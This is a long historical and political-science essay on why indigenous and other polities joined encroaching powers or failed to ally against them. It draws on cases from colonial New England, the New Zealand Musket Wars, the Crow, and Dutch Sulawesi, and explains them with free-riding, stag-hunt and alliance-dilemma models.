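Unlike the Tlaxcalans and the Tarascans, the native peoples of New England had seen by 1640 what happens to a region after Europeans have lived there for a while. More than 20,000 English people had crossed to the region since 1629 or would soon do so, according to Plimoth Patuxet Museums' *Excerpt from speech made by Narragansett sachem Miantonomi*. In 1637 English soldiers had burned a fortified Pequot village at Mystic, in today's Connecticut, and killed between 400 and 600 people, mostly women, children and the elderly.

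The Narragansetts, who lived around Narragansett Bay in Rhode Island, had sided with the English in that war, though the Pequots had asked them not to. William Bradford, the governor of Plymouth colony, recorded the Pequots' argument that the English were spreading over the country and that the Narragansetts would only be preparing their own ruin if they helped to destroy the Pequots. The Narragansetts had fought the Pequots for years and rejected the appeal.

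Miantonomi, a Narragansett sachem, or chief, soon had reason to regret it. His brother captured a group of Pequots and handed them to the English. When Miantonomi went to see the most important prisoner, the English thrust pikes at him, and he dared not go near the door. "Did ever friends deal so with friends?" he asked the colonist Roger Williams, whose letter the Massachusetts Historical Society has published. Native Northeast Portal's *Treaty of Hartford (1743 Copy)* preserves the peace terms of 1638, which gave him further cause for complaint. He and Uncas, the Mohegan sachem, had to bring any quarrel between them to the English and accept the decision, and neither could occupy Pequot land without English permission.

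A few years later Miantonomi crossed to Montauk, at the eastern end of Long Island, and asked the people there to join a war on the English. An English officer who lived nearby later wrote down what he had learned of the speech (Gardener, in *So Must We Be One..., Otherwise We Shall Be All Gone Shortly*). Miantonomi said that all Indians should be as united as the English were, "otherwise we shall be all gone shortly". He said their fathers had plenty of deer, turkeys and fish, but now the English were mowing the grass and felling the trees, English cattle ate what was left, English hogs spoiled the clam banks, and everyone would starve.

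He also planned for three fires to give the signal on a clear night forty days later. The next day, all the peoples from east to west would attack at once and kill every man, woman and child. They would spare the cows to eat until the deer recovered.

The old men of Montauk liked the idea. Their sachem, Wyandanch, had been away, and they told him nothing about it for three days. He went to Gardener, who suggested how to find out, and Gardener then sent the whole story to the leaders of Connecticut and New Haven. The old men secretly sent a canoe across by moonlight to tell the Narragansetts that the English knew.

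Gardener, a friend of Wyandanch, wrote this in 1660 and heard the speech at second or third hand, so he may well have made the plot sound tidier than it was. But as an English military engineer, he had no obvious reason to invent a grievance about hogs and clams, so at least that complaint is probably Miantonomi's own.

The English were not sure what to believe either. In September 1642 three Indians told three leading colonists in Connecticut and New Haven that a general massacre would follow the harvest. Connecticut wanted to attack immediately. Massachusetts refused because, according to its governor's diary (*Winthrop's Journal* (Winthrop, 2022 edition)), similar reports had come in almost every year and had turned out to be rumours spread by one native faction against another. This one might have grown out of the enmity between Miantonomi and Uncas. Miantonomi came to Boston and demanded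 to face his accusers, offering to prove Uncas's treachery to his face. The magistrates questioned him for most of two days and let him go.

### Why the warning was not enough

Wyandanch already knew that the English were dangerous. On an earlier visit, Miantonomi had urged him to stop giving them wampum, the shell beads that served as money and tribute. Wyandanch answered that if he stopped, the English would come and kill his people, as they had killed the Pequots. He feared the English at least as much as Miantonomi did, but he responded by staying on good terms with them, while Miantonomi planned a rising.

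Miantonomi was also poorly placed to call for brotherhood on Long Island. Gardener mentions that the Narragansetts used to receive presents when they visited, but that this time Miantonomi gave presents instead. The Montauks had known him as a collector of tribute, and they could expect him to be in charge if the rising succeeded.

Uncas had even more to lose from a Narragansett victory. In another letter held by the Massachusetts Historical Society, Williams wrote in 1637 that Uncas was "but a litle Sachim" with no more than 40 or 50 Mohegans of his own, and that he had gathered some 300 men by taking in Pequots and their allies. Aleksandrov (2023) adds in *Survival, Adaptation, and Bargains* that Uncas had earlier tried and failed to become chief sachem of the Pequots. He had gained very little from Native politics, and did much better by supplying the English with accusations against his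 rivals, including the charge that Miantonomi was organising a conspiracy.

In the summer of 1643 Uncas attacked Sequasson, a sachem on the Connecticut River and kinsman of Miantonomi. Miantonomi asked the governor of Massachusetts whether the English would take offence if he made war on Uncas. The governor replied that if Uncas had wronged him and would not make amends, Miantonomi could take his own course. Miantonomi marched with nearly 1,000 men against 300 or 400, and lost. His coat of mail slowed him down, and two of his own captains seized him and took him to Uncas, hoping to save themselves, but Uncas killed them both immediately.

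So Miantonomi, who had warned everybody about the English, used up his army fighting another native people. According to Wyandanch, whose explanation Gardener passed on, somebody always gave away the Narragansetts' plots, so they had decided to leave the English alone until they had destroyed Uncas and Wyandanch. On this account, Miantonomi still thought the English were the greater danger but was dealing first with the neighbours who informed on him. That motive is believable, though to the Mohegans his attack must have looked exactly like the old feud.

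Uncas took his prisoner, Miantonomi, to the English at Hartford. Massachusetts, Plymouth, Connecticut and New Haven had agreed that May to form a confederation, and their commissioners met in Boston in September to decide what to do with him. Winthrop, who presided, admits that they thought it unsafe to free Miantonomi but lacked sufficient grounds to put him to death. They consulted five ministers, who all favoured killing him. According to the commissioners' own record, printed with the *Articles of Confederation*, they advised Uncas to kill Miantonomi in Uncas's own territory, with English witnesses, and promised to protect Uncas afterwards. On the road between Hartford and Windsor, Uncas's brother came up behind Miantonomi and split his head with a hatchet.

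The colonies had many disagreements, including over a war in 1642 that Connecticut wanted and Massachusetts would not join. But within about a year or two of Miantonomi telling the Montauks to be one as the English were, the English had put their union in writing. Their articles required all four colonies to share the cost of defence and barred any colony from starting a war without the consent of six of the eight commissioners, except in an emergency.

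### Did Uncas choose badly?

Aleksandrov does not think Uncas was wrong to side with the English. The Mohegans kept their core territory and ran most of their own affairs for the rest of Uncas's long life, which few of their neighbours managed. Aleksandrov also argues that colonial growth was far from assured at the time, and Winthrop's diary supports this. In 1642 the price of land and cattle had collapsed, few newcomers were arriving, and settlers were leaving for the West Indies, Dutch territory and England. A Mohegan could reasonably have thought that autumn that the English had reached their peak.

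Uncas can't plead ignorance of what the English were capable of. He had been their ally at Mystic and, by Aleksandrov's account, was the only native ally who did not abandon them after the massacre. He saw the danger they posed but considered the Narragansetts a greater one, and for the Mohegans of his own lifetime he was probably right. Yet his choice also helped to remove the one leader who was trying to organise everybody else. Whether it was a mistake depends on whether one judges it by its effect on the Mohegans, the only people Uncas was asked to lead, or on the native peoples of New England as a whole.

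Early in 1644 Miantonomi's successor, Pessacus, sent a present to Boston and asked permission to fight Uncas. The governor refused the present and told him that if he fought Uncas, "the English would all fall upon them". Later that year the Narragansett sachems placed themselves and their lands under the protection of King Charles I. Drake (1995) explains in *Symbol of a Failed Strategy* that they hoped becoming the king's subjects would protect them from the neighbouring colonists, who were also his subjects, and from other natives who might attack them.

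## Why did rulers compete for the encroacher's favour?

The Narragansett sachems submitted to King Charles in 1644 because they needed something that only the English could give them, not because they had come to like the English. Most other rulers who joined an encroacher did so for the same reason. Some wanted weapons, some wanted help against a stronger neighbour, and some wanted an outsider to settle quarrels they couldn't settle themselves.

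Stephen Walt treated bandwagoning as giving in to a threat and found it rare. Randall Schweller objected in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that this leaves out states that join the stronger side because they expect to gain, which they may do even if nobody is threatening them. In his view, states balance to keep what they have and bandwagon to get what they want. He compares bandwagoning states to delegates at an American party convention who back the likely winner in the hope of rewards.

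Before Louis XIV of France attacked the Dutch in 1672, he offered rewards to nearly all the powers that had previously opposed him. He promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and land around the Scheldt estuary. Several German princes took French subsidies, and the Austrian emperor agreed to stay neutral. Napoleon later enlarged Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg at the expense of the tiny German states around them. The ruler of Baden said in his treaty with France that he was joining because a new war threatened the independence of the German states. But he had already gained a good deal of land with French help, and presumably hoped for more.

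Schweller chose these examples to make his case, so they show that rulers sometimes join for gain, but not how often they do. Walt had examined whether American and Soviet aid bought allies in the Middle East and found little evidence that it did.

### Muskets in New Zealand

Hongi Hika led Ngāpuhi, a large tribe in the far north of New Zealand. According to RNZ's *The Musket Wars*, he believed his people would be unbeatable if they could get enough muskets, which only Europeans could supply. So during the 1810s he and other chiefs encouraged missionaries to settle in the Bay of Islands. Hongi never became a Christian, but he knew a mission would attract trade.

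He wanted the guns to use against other Māori. The fighting began with a rivalry between Ngāpuhi and another northern tribe, Ngāti Whātua, according to NZHistory, a New Zealand government history site. Ngāpuhi had the most muskets at first and raided as far as Cook Strait, at the other end of the North Island. They made their captives produce goods to trade for more muskets, according to the national museum, Te Papa.

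Ngāpuhi's neighbours now had to buy muskets too. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two tribes each decide whether to buy, with the invented payoffs below. The first number in each pair is the tribe's own payoff, and the second is its neighbour's.

| | Neighbour abstains | Neighbour buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tribe abstains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Tribe buys | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

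If neither buys guns, they go on as before and each gets 3. If only one buys them, it can take land and captives from the other, so it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both buy them, neither has an advantage and both have to pay, so each gets 1.

If its neighbour abstains, a tribe gets 4 by buying and 3 by abstaining. If its neighbour buys, it gets 1 by buying and 0 by abstaining. Each tribe therefore does better to buy whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither had bought. The free-riding villages in the valley had the same problem, except that the tribes were overdoing something harmful rather than neglecting something useful.

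Trust would not have solved this, because a tribe would gain by buying muskets even if it was certain its neighbour would not. An agreement to do without muskets would have needed someone to watch every ship and punish cheating, and a tribe that kept its word while its neighbour armed might not have survived. Māori did try other ways of avoiding war. Watters's *Musket wars* lists diplomacy, arranged marriages, gifts and getting away.

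The musket trader sells nothing if neither tribe buys and the most if both do. He therefore does best when the tribes' combined total is lowest, at 2 instead of 4 or 6. He doesn't need to care which tribe wins. He also keeps his customers, because muskets need powder, lead and repairs. Tribes had to raise more pigs and potatoes to pay for all this, according to Keane's *Musket wars*. Sydney merchants did very well out of the trade, though the source is a personal blog (drhsinghnz, *Trading Death*).

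The traders could cause all this without a plan, just by selling to anyone who could pay. As far as we know, they were not trying to weaken Māori for a later conquest, and Britain did not annex New Zealand until 1840.

Keane puts the dead at up to 20,000, including indirect deaths, and the population was perhaps 100,000. The table makes the result look more even than it was, because it leaves out timing. Ngāpuhi armed first, so for some years they got 4 while others got 0. Uneasy truces followed around 1830, when almost every tribe had muskets, but by then some tribes had lost a great many people. The survivors also depended on Europeans for ammunition.

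### The Crow and the United States

The Crow of the northern Plains allied with an encroacher mainly for protection. By 1848, when their future chief Plenty Coups was born, smallpox had cut their numbers by at least 80 per cent, to 2,000 people at most, and they had enemies on every side, according to the National Park Service's *Chief Plenty Coups*. The strongest were the Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux. In a history of Plains warfare, Ewers recounts that French explorers far to the east had heard as early as the 1660s that the neighbours of the Sioux were extremely afraid of them.

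In 1876 the United States was at war with the Lakota and the Cheyenne. Hoping for a swift victory, the Americans turned to the Crow and the Shoshone, who had been enemies of the Lakota for generations. Nicholas describes this as a tactical manoeuvre. Plenty Coups became a Crow chief that year, aged 28, according to the Buffalo Bill Center of the West's *From Warrior to Statesman* (2025). Crow warriors were on the American side at the Little Bighorn, where the Lakota and Cheyenne won.

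Plenty Coups later explained the alliance to the writer Frank Linderman, in a passage reprinted in the Montana Office of Public Instruction's *Hearing Native Voices*. He said the Lakota, Cheyenne and Arapaho had always combined against the Crow, greatly outnumbered them and, when he was young, had better weapons. When other tribes asked the Crow to join them against the whites, the Crow refused because the whites were strong and "without number in their own country". The chiefs reasoned that they had always fought the three tribes and might as well gain the whites' friendship by doing so.

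He thought the Crow had taken the only course that might save their land. He denied that they had acted out of love for the white man, "who was already crowding other tribes into our country", or out of hatred for the Lakota, though he admitted that the complete destruction of his old enemies would have pleased him.

His words call for some caution. The Montana Office of Public Instruction warns that translators of such speeches often edited or summarised them, and Plenty Coups was defending a decision he had helped carry out decades before. But his reasoning is coherent. Unlike Tlaxcala's kings, he expected the newcomers to win whatever his own people did. A chief who believes this doesn't expect joining the resistance to save his people's independence, so he has to think about what terms he can get from the newcomers.

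If every tribe reasons like this, the encroacher meets less resistance, which makes the belief more likely to come true. But a people of about 2,000 could hardly have changed the outcome by fighting on the other side. The Lakota disagreed about what to do. Red Cloud and his followers settled near a government agency and drew rations, while Sitting Bull and Crazy Horse fought on.

The Crow kept a reservation in their own country, though the government went on reducing it. In an 1890 speech, Plenty Coups asked the government to remove the white cattlemen who grazed Crow land without paying. He wanted those who stayed to hire as many Crow as white workers, at the same pay, and he wanted white men to buy hay from the Crow instead of cutting it on the reservation. Sitting Bull had fled to Canada and surrendered in 1881, saying that his followers were tired of cold and hunger. Neither the Crow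 nor Sitting Bull's people ended up free of the government, but the Crow had avoided exile and a losing war.

### Arung Palakka and the Dutch company

Goa was the strongest power in eastern Indonesia in the mid-seventeenth century. Its capital was Makassar, on the southern peninsula of Sulawesi, and its neighbours included Bone and Soppeng, two kingdoms of the Bugis people. Goa had conquered Bone early in the century, and in 1660 it crushed a Bugis rebellion. *The Heritage of Arung Palakka* (Andaya 1981) follows one of the defeated leaders into exile.

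Arung Palakka, a Bugis prince, escaped with a handful of followers and went to the ruler of Soppeng. He said he was leaving to look for someone who could help their people, and he left with about 60 kilograms of gold. The ruler told the princes going with him not to return until they found someone who could oppose Goa, even if they had to go to the ends of the earth. According to Bugis tradition, Arung Palakka vowed to offer up the heart of a member of Goa's royal family and a hundred water buffaloes with gold-tipped horns if he succeeded.

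He found the Dutch East India Company at Batavia, today's Jakarta. The company had its own quarrel with Goa, because it wanted to control trade and because fifteen Dutchmen who went to inspect a shipwreck off Makassar had been murdered. Goa offered money as compensation, but the Dutch refused it.

Goa tried to come to terms with the company too. In 1666 a Makassar source told a Dutch envoy that in return for peace, Goa's sultan, Hasanuddin, would want the Dutch to accept his occupation of lands that the sultan of Ternate also claimed, and to hand over the Bugis refugees. He would also have been content to see the refugees exiled to Ceylon. So Arung Palakka had to worry that his hosts might trade him away. Goa's leaders, for their part, had exiled a powerful noble in 1664 and were terrified that he would go to Batavia and join the Bugis.

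The company and the Bugis went to war with Goa in 1666. Makassar was a strong opponent, with diplomatic connections that reached from the Moluccas to Mecca, according to Mostert (2018). Defeating it took three years and many local allies. Under a treaty signed in November 1667, Goa gave up its claims over the Bugis, freed the captive ruler of Soppeng and owed the company 250,000 rijksdaalders. It had to expel the English and Portuguese and let only the company import cloth and Chinese goods. The treaty also made the Dutch commander the mediator in any dispute between the allies. Goa fought on, and its royal citadel fell in 1669.

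Arung Palakka then ruled Bone from 1672 until his death in 1696 and dominated all of South Sulawesi. The company mostly kept to trade and foreign relations and left the rest to him. He sent troops to its wars in Java and Sumbawa. After he died, the Dutch headquarters wanted to approve the next ruler, but Bone's electors told the local governor that they had come to inform him of their choice, not to consult him, and he gave way.

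Andaya concludes that Arung Palakka used the Dutch to change his own society more than they used him. That is a fair reading, though his power rested on a general belief that the company would back him against any challenger. Many thousands of people also fled South Sulawesi to escape his rule. After Indonesia won independence from the Netherlands, Bugis and Makassar people argued over whether he or Hasanuddin was the true national hero, since Arung Palakka had helped the Dutch against "fellow Indonesians". But Indonesia did not exist in 1660, and the empire occupying his country then was Goa.

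### Inviting a judge

In 1795 the company sent ships to close its unprofitable outpost at Parigi, in Central Sulawesi. The local people were determined to stop them. The Dutch recovered their guns, but angry chiefs detained the commander and two other soldiers, and nobody saw them again.

Henley tells this story in *Conflict, Justice, and the Stranger-King* (2004) to show that some communities wanted the Dutch to stay. A "stranger-king" is a paramount chief of foreign origin who owes his position partly to having no stake in local rivalries. Anthropologists had described such chiefs in the Pacific, and Henley argues that the Dutch played a similar role in northern Sulawesi. Chiefs there invited the Dutch in because they trusted a foreigner more than they trusted each other.

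Most people in the region had no state. Villages raided each other for heads, and a local chief who judged a dispute was often related to one side. A complete outsider had no relatives to favour, was rich enough to be hard to bribe, and was strong enough to take on whichever party rejected his verdict. The feuds were a collective-action problem. Everyone might have preferred peace, but a family that gave up revenge first looked weak and invited another attack, unless somebody else would punish the attacker.

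The Dutch had little force with which to impose themselves. In 1769 they ran Minahasa, the district around the port of Manado, with 47 employees, 36 of them soldiers. Yet petty kings from the Sangir islands, some 200 kilometres to the north, often came to Manado to have their disputes heard. In the second half of the eighteenth century, a quarter of the political treaties that the Dutch East India Company signed in Asia were with the chiefdoms of northern Sulawesi, although the region was worth little to it.

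Three times in the eighteenth century, the Dutch tried to save money by giving a Minahasan chief special judicial powers. The chiefs used these powers to favour their relatives, and the worst of the local wars followed. This is the best evidence for Henley's argument, because it suggests that people wanted an outsider's judgement and that a stronger local judge would not have satisfied them.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from Dutch officials, who liked to think that people wanted them there. Henley calls one of their reports "rather smug" and notes that local wars continued in Minahasa until 1809, despite all the disputes the Dutch judged. But he also cites the anthropologist Tania Li. Hill farmers in Central Sulawesi told her that their ancestors had lived in fear and that strong government had made life safer.

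Another objection, which Henley credits to the scholar Albert Schrauwers, is that arbitration was often a step towards conquest. The raja of Mori, for example, offered to mediate in every quarrel among the hill peoples near him. If only one side accepted, he joined the war on that side. Such a mediator profits from quarrels and has little reason to want them to stop. Gibson (2008) doubts the comparison with the Pacific because its islands were so isolated that they are a poor model for anywhere else.

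I think the strongest objection concerns what happened later.

In most of Sulawesi, more or less explicit contracts limited what a king could do, and his nobles could realistically threaten violence if he broke them (Henley and Caldwell 2008, *Kings and Covenants*). Such threats work only if the ruler can't get soldiers elsewhere. In 1809 the Dutch put down the last serious rising in Minahasa with European and Moluccan troops, helped by other Minahasans. By the middle of the century, the chiefs who had once asked the Dutch to act as judge could no longer remove them, and the Dutch were making 100,000 Minahasans spend up to half their working time growing coffee and building roads. Several European observers thought resistance was impossible largely because the districts were jealous of each other.

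### What local allies were worth to a conqueror

European armies in Asia and Africa were often small, poorly equipped and far from home. The political scientist Paul MacDonald argued in *Networks of Domination* (2014) that their success depended heavily on whom they already knew. In his theory, conquest is easiest where the conqueror has close ties with local elites and those elites have few ties with one another. The ties can be commercial, political or cultural. McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues discuss the book with MacDonald in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (2015).

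Local allies supplied conquerors with soldiers, guides and information about who was likely to resist. MacDonald thinks it mattered that these ties were older than the war, because conquerors then knew which allies were reliable and the allies had some experience of whether the conquerors kept their promises. MacDonald's main cases are the British conquests in India between 1798 and 1805, southern Africa between 1842 and 1854, and Nigeria between 1884 and 1897. In the north Indian state of Awadh, members of the royal family competed for British help in taking the throne after the ruler died in 1797. MacDonald contrasts these conquests with the American occupation of Iraq after 2003. The Americans won the war easily but knew few people who could help them govern.

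The reviewers accept that local allies mattered but question how much earlier ties mattered. Peter Liberman points out that the peoples of the Niger Delta had few ties with the British and were conquered anyway, because they were divided. Adria Lawrence notes that in South Africa and Nigeria the British could make allies during the conquest. An invasion may also destroy the trust that earlier dealings built, as she thinks happened with the French in Morocco.

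Liberman also gives more weight to weapons. Nearly half of all such conquests since 1815 took place in the 1880s and 1890s, when Europeans had new rifles that were slow to reach everyone else. Ethiopia was an exception because its emperor, Menelik II, had amassed an unusually large stock of modern rifles, and he defeated Italy in 1896. Buying foreign guns therefore amounts to joining the encroacher only when the buyer uses them against his neighbours.

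MacDonald finds that weak or isolated elites are the most willing to collaborate but have the least to offer, a puzzle that Lawrence raises. A ruler could, however, be both desperate and useful, as Arung Palakka was. In 1660 he was a fugitive hiding among boulders, with nothing to lose by approaching the Dutch, but he came from two kingdoms where many people hated Goa.

### Did the allies do better than those who fought?

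Over one generation, rulers who won the encroacher's favour usually did better than those who resisted. Bone dominated South Sulawesi while Goa owed an indemnity, the Crow were better off than the Lakota, and Tlaxcala kept its own town council under Spain. Over a longer period the difference shrank. Dutch troops occupied Bone in 1905, and the Crow and the Lakota both ended up on reservations. Rulers also tended to gain more than their subjects, many of whom had to fight or leave home.

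These examples probably make collaboration look more rewarding than it was, since successful allies left dynasties or reservations that preserved their stories. Some allies, such as the Narragansetts, got very little. Schweller recounts that Venice joined the French in Italy in return for a promise of half of Lombardy, and that within about a decade France, Spain and Austria had combined to carve up Venice's own lands.

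An encroacher values an ally's help most while somebody else is still resisting. The Army wanted Crow warriors because Sitting Bull was fighting, and if every tribe on the Plains had offered to join, the Army would have had little reason to reward any of them. A ruler can therefore do well by joining, but the same policy wouldn't work if all his neighbours adopted it. His own advantage may also shrink over time, since each victory he helps to win leaves the encroacher with less need of him.

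Minahasa fits this pattern best. Minahasans helped the Dutch defeat other Minahasans, and the Dutch imposed heavy labour demands after the last serious resistance had ended. The Crow fit it less well. They had lost much of their military value by 1890, but the railway had arrived in 1882 and would have brought cattlemen to their land even if they had kept that value.

Arung Palakka is the main exception, because he was at his most powerful after the company had defeated its rival, Goa. The company did not want the expense of governing South Sulawesi, and it still needed troops for its wars elsewhere. He could keep order there and supply soldiers, so the Dutch kept rewarding his friendship for another 27 years.

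## Why do free-riding and distrust stop an alliance that all would gain from?

Tlaxcala's kings feared the Mexica more than the Spaniards, and Arung Palakka wanted help that only the Dutch could give him. But an alliance can fail without either motive. Every polity in a region may see the encroacher coming, have no worse enemy next door, and be unmoved by any offer. They may all know that they would gain by fighting together. Even then, free-riding or distrust may keep some of them from joining.

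### Defence as a public good

A fort in a mountain pass protects every village behind it, including any that refused to help build it, and protecting one more village costs little or nothing. Economists call such protection a public good. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that groups tend to provide too little of the public goods they want. In a very large group, each member's share of the benefit is so small that usually nobody pays voluntarily, which is why states collect taxes. Members of a small group may each pay something, but they pay too little because they ignore what their spending is worth to the others.

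*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied this to military alliances, using two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Here is a version with invented numbers. Each company of soldiers costs 10, whichever country pays for it, and protects both. Big Atlantis has twice as much to protect, so each company is worth twice as much to it as it is to Little Atlantis. Each additional company is worth less than the one before.

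| Company | Worth to Big Atlantis | Worth to Little Atlantis | Worth to both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 2nd | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| 3rd | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| 4th | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 5th | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Without an alliance, Big Atlantis would pay for four companies and Little Atlantis for three. Once they are allies, Little Atlantis notices that Big Atlantis will keep four companies whatever happens. A fifth would cost Little Atlantis 10 and be worth only 4 to it, so it pays for none. If Little Atlantis started with three companies and Big Atlantis added a fourth, Little Atlantis would save 10 by dismissing one of its own and lose only 8 in protection. Big Atlantis would then replace the missing company, and this would go on until Big Atlantis was paying for all four.

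Big Atlantis pays the whole cost for two-thirds of the benefit. The alliance is also one company short, because a fifth company would be worth 12 to the two countries together, but neither will buy it alone. The example exaggerates a little because it ignores that Big Atlantis gets poorer as it spends. When Olson and Zeckhauser allow for this, they show that Little Atlantis may pay something, but still less than its share.

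Big Atlantis could threaten to leave the alliance, but Little Atlantis has little reason to believe the threat. If the defence collapsed, Big Atlantis would lose more than Little Atlantis would, and conquering Little Atlantis would make an encroacher stronger. Even if the threat worked, Big Atlantis would gain only a small country's contribution.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the idea on the 14 members of NATO that had armed forces in 1964. The United States, with by far the largest economy, spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, with the smallest, spent 1.7 per cent. Across all 14, the rank correlation between economic size and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. The main exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent, partly to fight an independence movement in Angola.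 Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73. But fourteen countries in one year is thin evidence, and the United States had other reasons to keep a large army.

Allies of equal size have a different problem. *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Warwick, describes two countries that can each defend the whole region or only their homeland. If a safe region is worth 10 to each and defending it costs 6, each gets 7 when they split the cost evenly. If only one defends the region, that country gets 4 and the other gets 10. If neither does, both get 0. Each country would rather defend the region alone than let it fall, but would much prefer to leave the job to the other. Both may therefore wait for the other to give in, which is known as buck-passing, and an encroacher can advance a long way in the meantime.

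### When free-riding matters less

In an all-out war, free-riding may almost disappear. Britain received a great deal of American help between 1941 and 1944 but did not cut its own war effort. Olson and Zeckhauser explain that a country in enough danger may put all the resources its allies save it into more defence. If so, free-riding should do most harm early, while the encroacher still looks manageable. That fits Levy and Thompson's finding that Europe's great powers allied against the leading land power only when it was close to hegemony.

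Mutual suspicion can also help an alliance. An ally that thinks it may one day have to fight its partners will keep a larger army than it needs for the common defence, and the alliance can use that army in the meantime. Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that quarrelsome alliances may still work reasonably well, although the allies will coordinate worse. But this holds only if the allies send their armies, and a suspicious ally may prefer to keep its troops at home.

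### The stag hunt

The ten villages were in a stag hunt when the pass was too wide to hold without all of them. The name comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who described hunters who could catch a stag if all of them kept to their posts. If one of them leaves to chase a passing hare, he gets something to eat, but the others lose the stag. In a stag hunt, everyone does best if all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates alone does worse than if he had played safe.

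Suppose two polities can each resist the encroaching power or play safe, perhaps by paying a tribute they can bear. The first number in each pair is the polity's own payoff.

| | Neighbour resists | Neighbour plays safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polity resists | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Polity plays safe | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither polity can gain by free-riding, because if its neighbour resists, it gets 4 by resisting too and only 3 by staying out. But if it resists alone, it gets nothing. Staying out is worth 3 whatever the neighbour does. If the polity puts the chance that its neighbour will resist at *p*, resisting is worth 4*p* on average, so it should resist only if *p* is above 75 per cent.

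This is hard with one partner and harder with more. Suppose the encroacher can be stopped only if everybody fights, and a polity thinks each partner is 90 per cent likely to come. With one partner, the chance that everyone comes is 90 per cent. With two it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, which is still enough. With three it is 73 per cent, which is too low for the polity to risk fighting, even though the third partner is as reliable as the others. With nine partners, as in the valley of ten villages, each would have to be about 97 per cent reliable.

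The partners are making the same calculation, which makes matters worse. A chief who realises that each of his neighbours puts the odds at 73 per cent should expect them all to stay at home. His trust in them falls from 90 per cent to almost nothing, even though none of them has done anything to lose it.

The multiplication is valid only if each partner's decision is independent of the others'. If the same thing would keep all of them away, such as a bad harvest across the whole region, either all of them will come or none will. The chance of a full turnout then stays at 90 per cent however many partners there are. Real neighbours probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

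An alliance could also make distrust less of a problem by arranging to have more fighters than it needs, but this brings back free-riding. Suppose three of the four polities would be enough. The chance that at least two of a polity's three partners come is 97 per cent, so it has little reason to worry about being left alone. But its own men now decide the outcome only if exactly two partners come, which happens 24 per cent of the time, so it may be tempted to keep them at home.

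The 75 per cent threshold depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from resisting alone were 2 instead of 0, because a lone polity could retreat to a strong fortress, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. It would also fall to 50 per cent if the payoff from joint victory were 6 instead of 4. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used the prisoner's dilemma to reach a similar conclusion about arms and rivalry between states. He argued that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited does them little harm, when they gain much from cooperating, and when each expects the other to cooperate. An outsider can also change the payoffs to raise the threshold, and Posner and colleagues use the stag hunt to work out how.

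### When victory makes an ally dangerous

Besides worrying about whether its allies will turn up, the polity may worry about what they will do after they win. An ally who takes the encroacher's land, guns or ports may then be the strongest power in the region. This is a commitment problem, meaning that someone can't make a believable promise because they may later gain by breaking it.

In the stag hunt with one partner, a polity that is certain its partner will fight may still stay out for fear of betrayal. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its partner will turn on it after the victory and leave it with nothing, joint resistance is worth 70 per cent of 4, or 2.8, which is less than the 3 it gets by playing safe. Any chance of betrayal above 25 per cent is enough to keep it out of the alliance.

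Even if a partner's ruler means his oath and plans no attack, he will die, and his successor will have a larger army and no encroacher to fear. Alliances formed between 1815 and 1944, excluding those of the United States, lasted less than ten years on average, according to a figure from the political scientist Brian Blankenship cited by Defense Priorities, an American foreign-policy think tank. A council deciding whether to help a neighbour grow stronger would be sensible to consider what that neighbour might do after the alliance ends.

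Asking what a polity would have done had it been certain that the others would fight doesn't fully explain why it stayed out. A polity that feared its allies would turn on it after victory would still have stayed out, so it would look like a free-rider or a rival. We should also ask what it would have done had it trusted its allies to keep the peace afterwards. Zuangua, the Tarascan ruler, had a related worry that the Mexica might sell his soldiers to the Spaniards.

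The encroacher's promises have the same defect. Tlaxcala's kings were promised three cities and never got them. So the safe payoff of 3 in the stag hunt may not be safe. A polity that realises the encroacher will come back for the rest should be more willing to resist, but it needs its neighbours to realise this too.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Governments sign treaties partly to reduce these doubts, but a treaty brings worries of its own. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes two of them. They are abandonment, where an ally fails to come when its partner needs it, and entrapment, where an ally drags its partner into a war over something the partner does not care about.

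Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A government can calm a nervous ally by promising unconditional support, but the ally may then pick fights. A vague promise lets the government restrain the ally by hinting that it might not help, but the ally may then doubt the alliance, and an enemy may decide that it can attack. The government would like to make both kinds of promise because, as Snyder points out, a weak one gives it more influence over its friend and a firm one gives it more influence over its enemy.

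In the years before 1914, the British foreign secretary Edward Grey understood that Germany felt encircled by Britain, France and Russia. He could do little to reassure it because he thought France and Russia might abandon Britain if he tried. He eventually warned Germany in 1914, when war was near, that Britain could not stay neutral, but by then it was too late to change German decisions. Historians disagree about whether an earlier and clearer statement would have prevented the war.

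The New England colonies' articles of 1643 seem to address both fears. The promise to share the cost of defence guarded against abandonment, and the rule that most commissioners had to agree to a war looks like a precaution against entrapment.

In Snyder's model, states are roughly equal in strength and none is an aggressor, but none can be sure of that. He treats an alliance against a state that has clearly shown itself to be expansionist as a different case. So the model applies better to threatened polities still arguing over who the encroacher is than to those that already agree. He also thinks it best fits the years from about 1870 to 1939, because earlier wars moved slowly enough for states to find allies after the fighting had begun.

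Both fears are still common. In *High, Dry and Allied*, Rubin (2026) cites France's failure to help Russia in its 1904–05 war as a documented case of abandonment, and describes European worries that the United States under Donald Trump might not defend its NATO allies. Leppo surveyed South Korean citizens and found that unreliable partners reduced their trust in an alliance and made them want their armed forces less closely integrated with the ally's.

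### Groups that share a disaster

Historians can rarely tell why an ally stayed at home, because rulers who were free-riding had good reason to claim they had been afraid. Laboratory researchers can rule out old feuds and bribes and see whether people cooperate.

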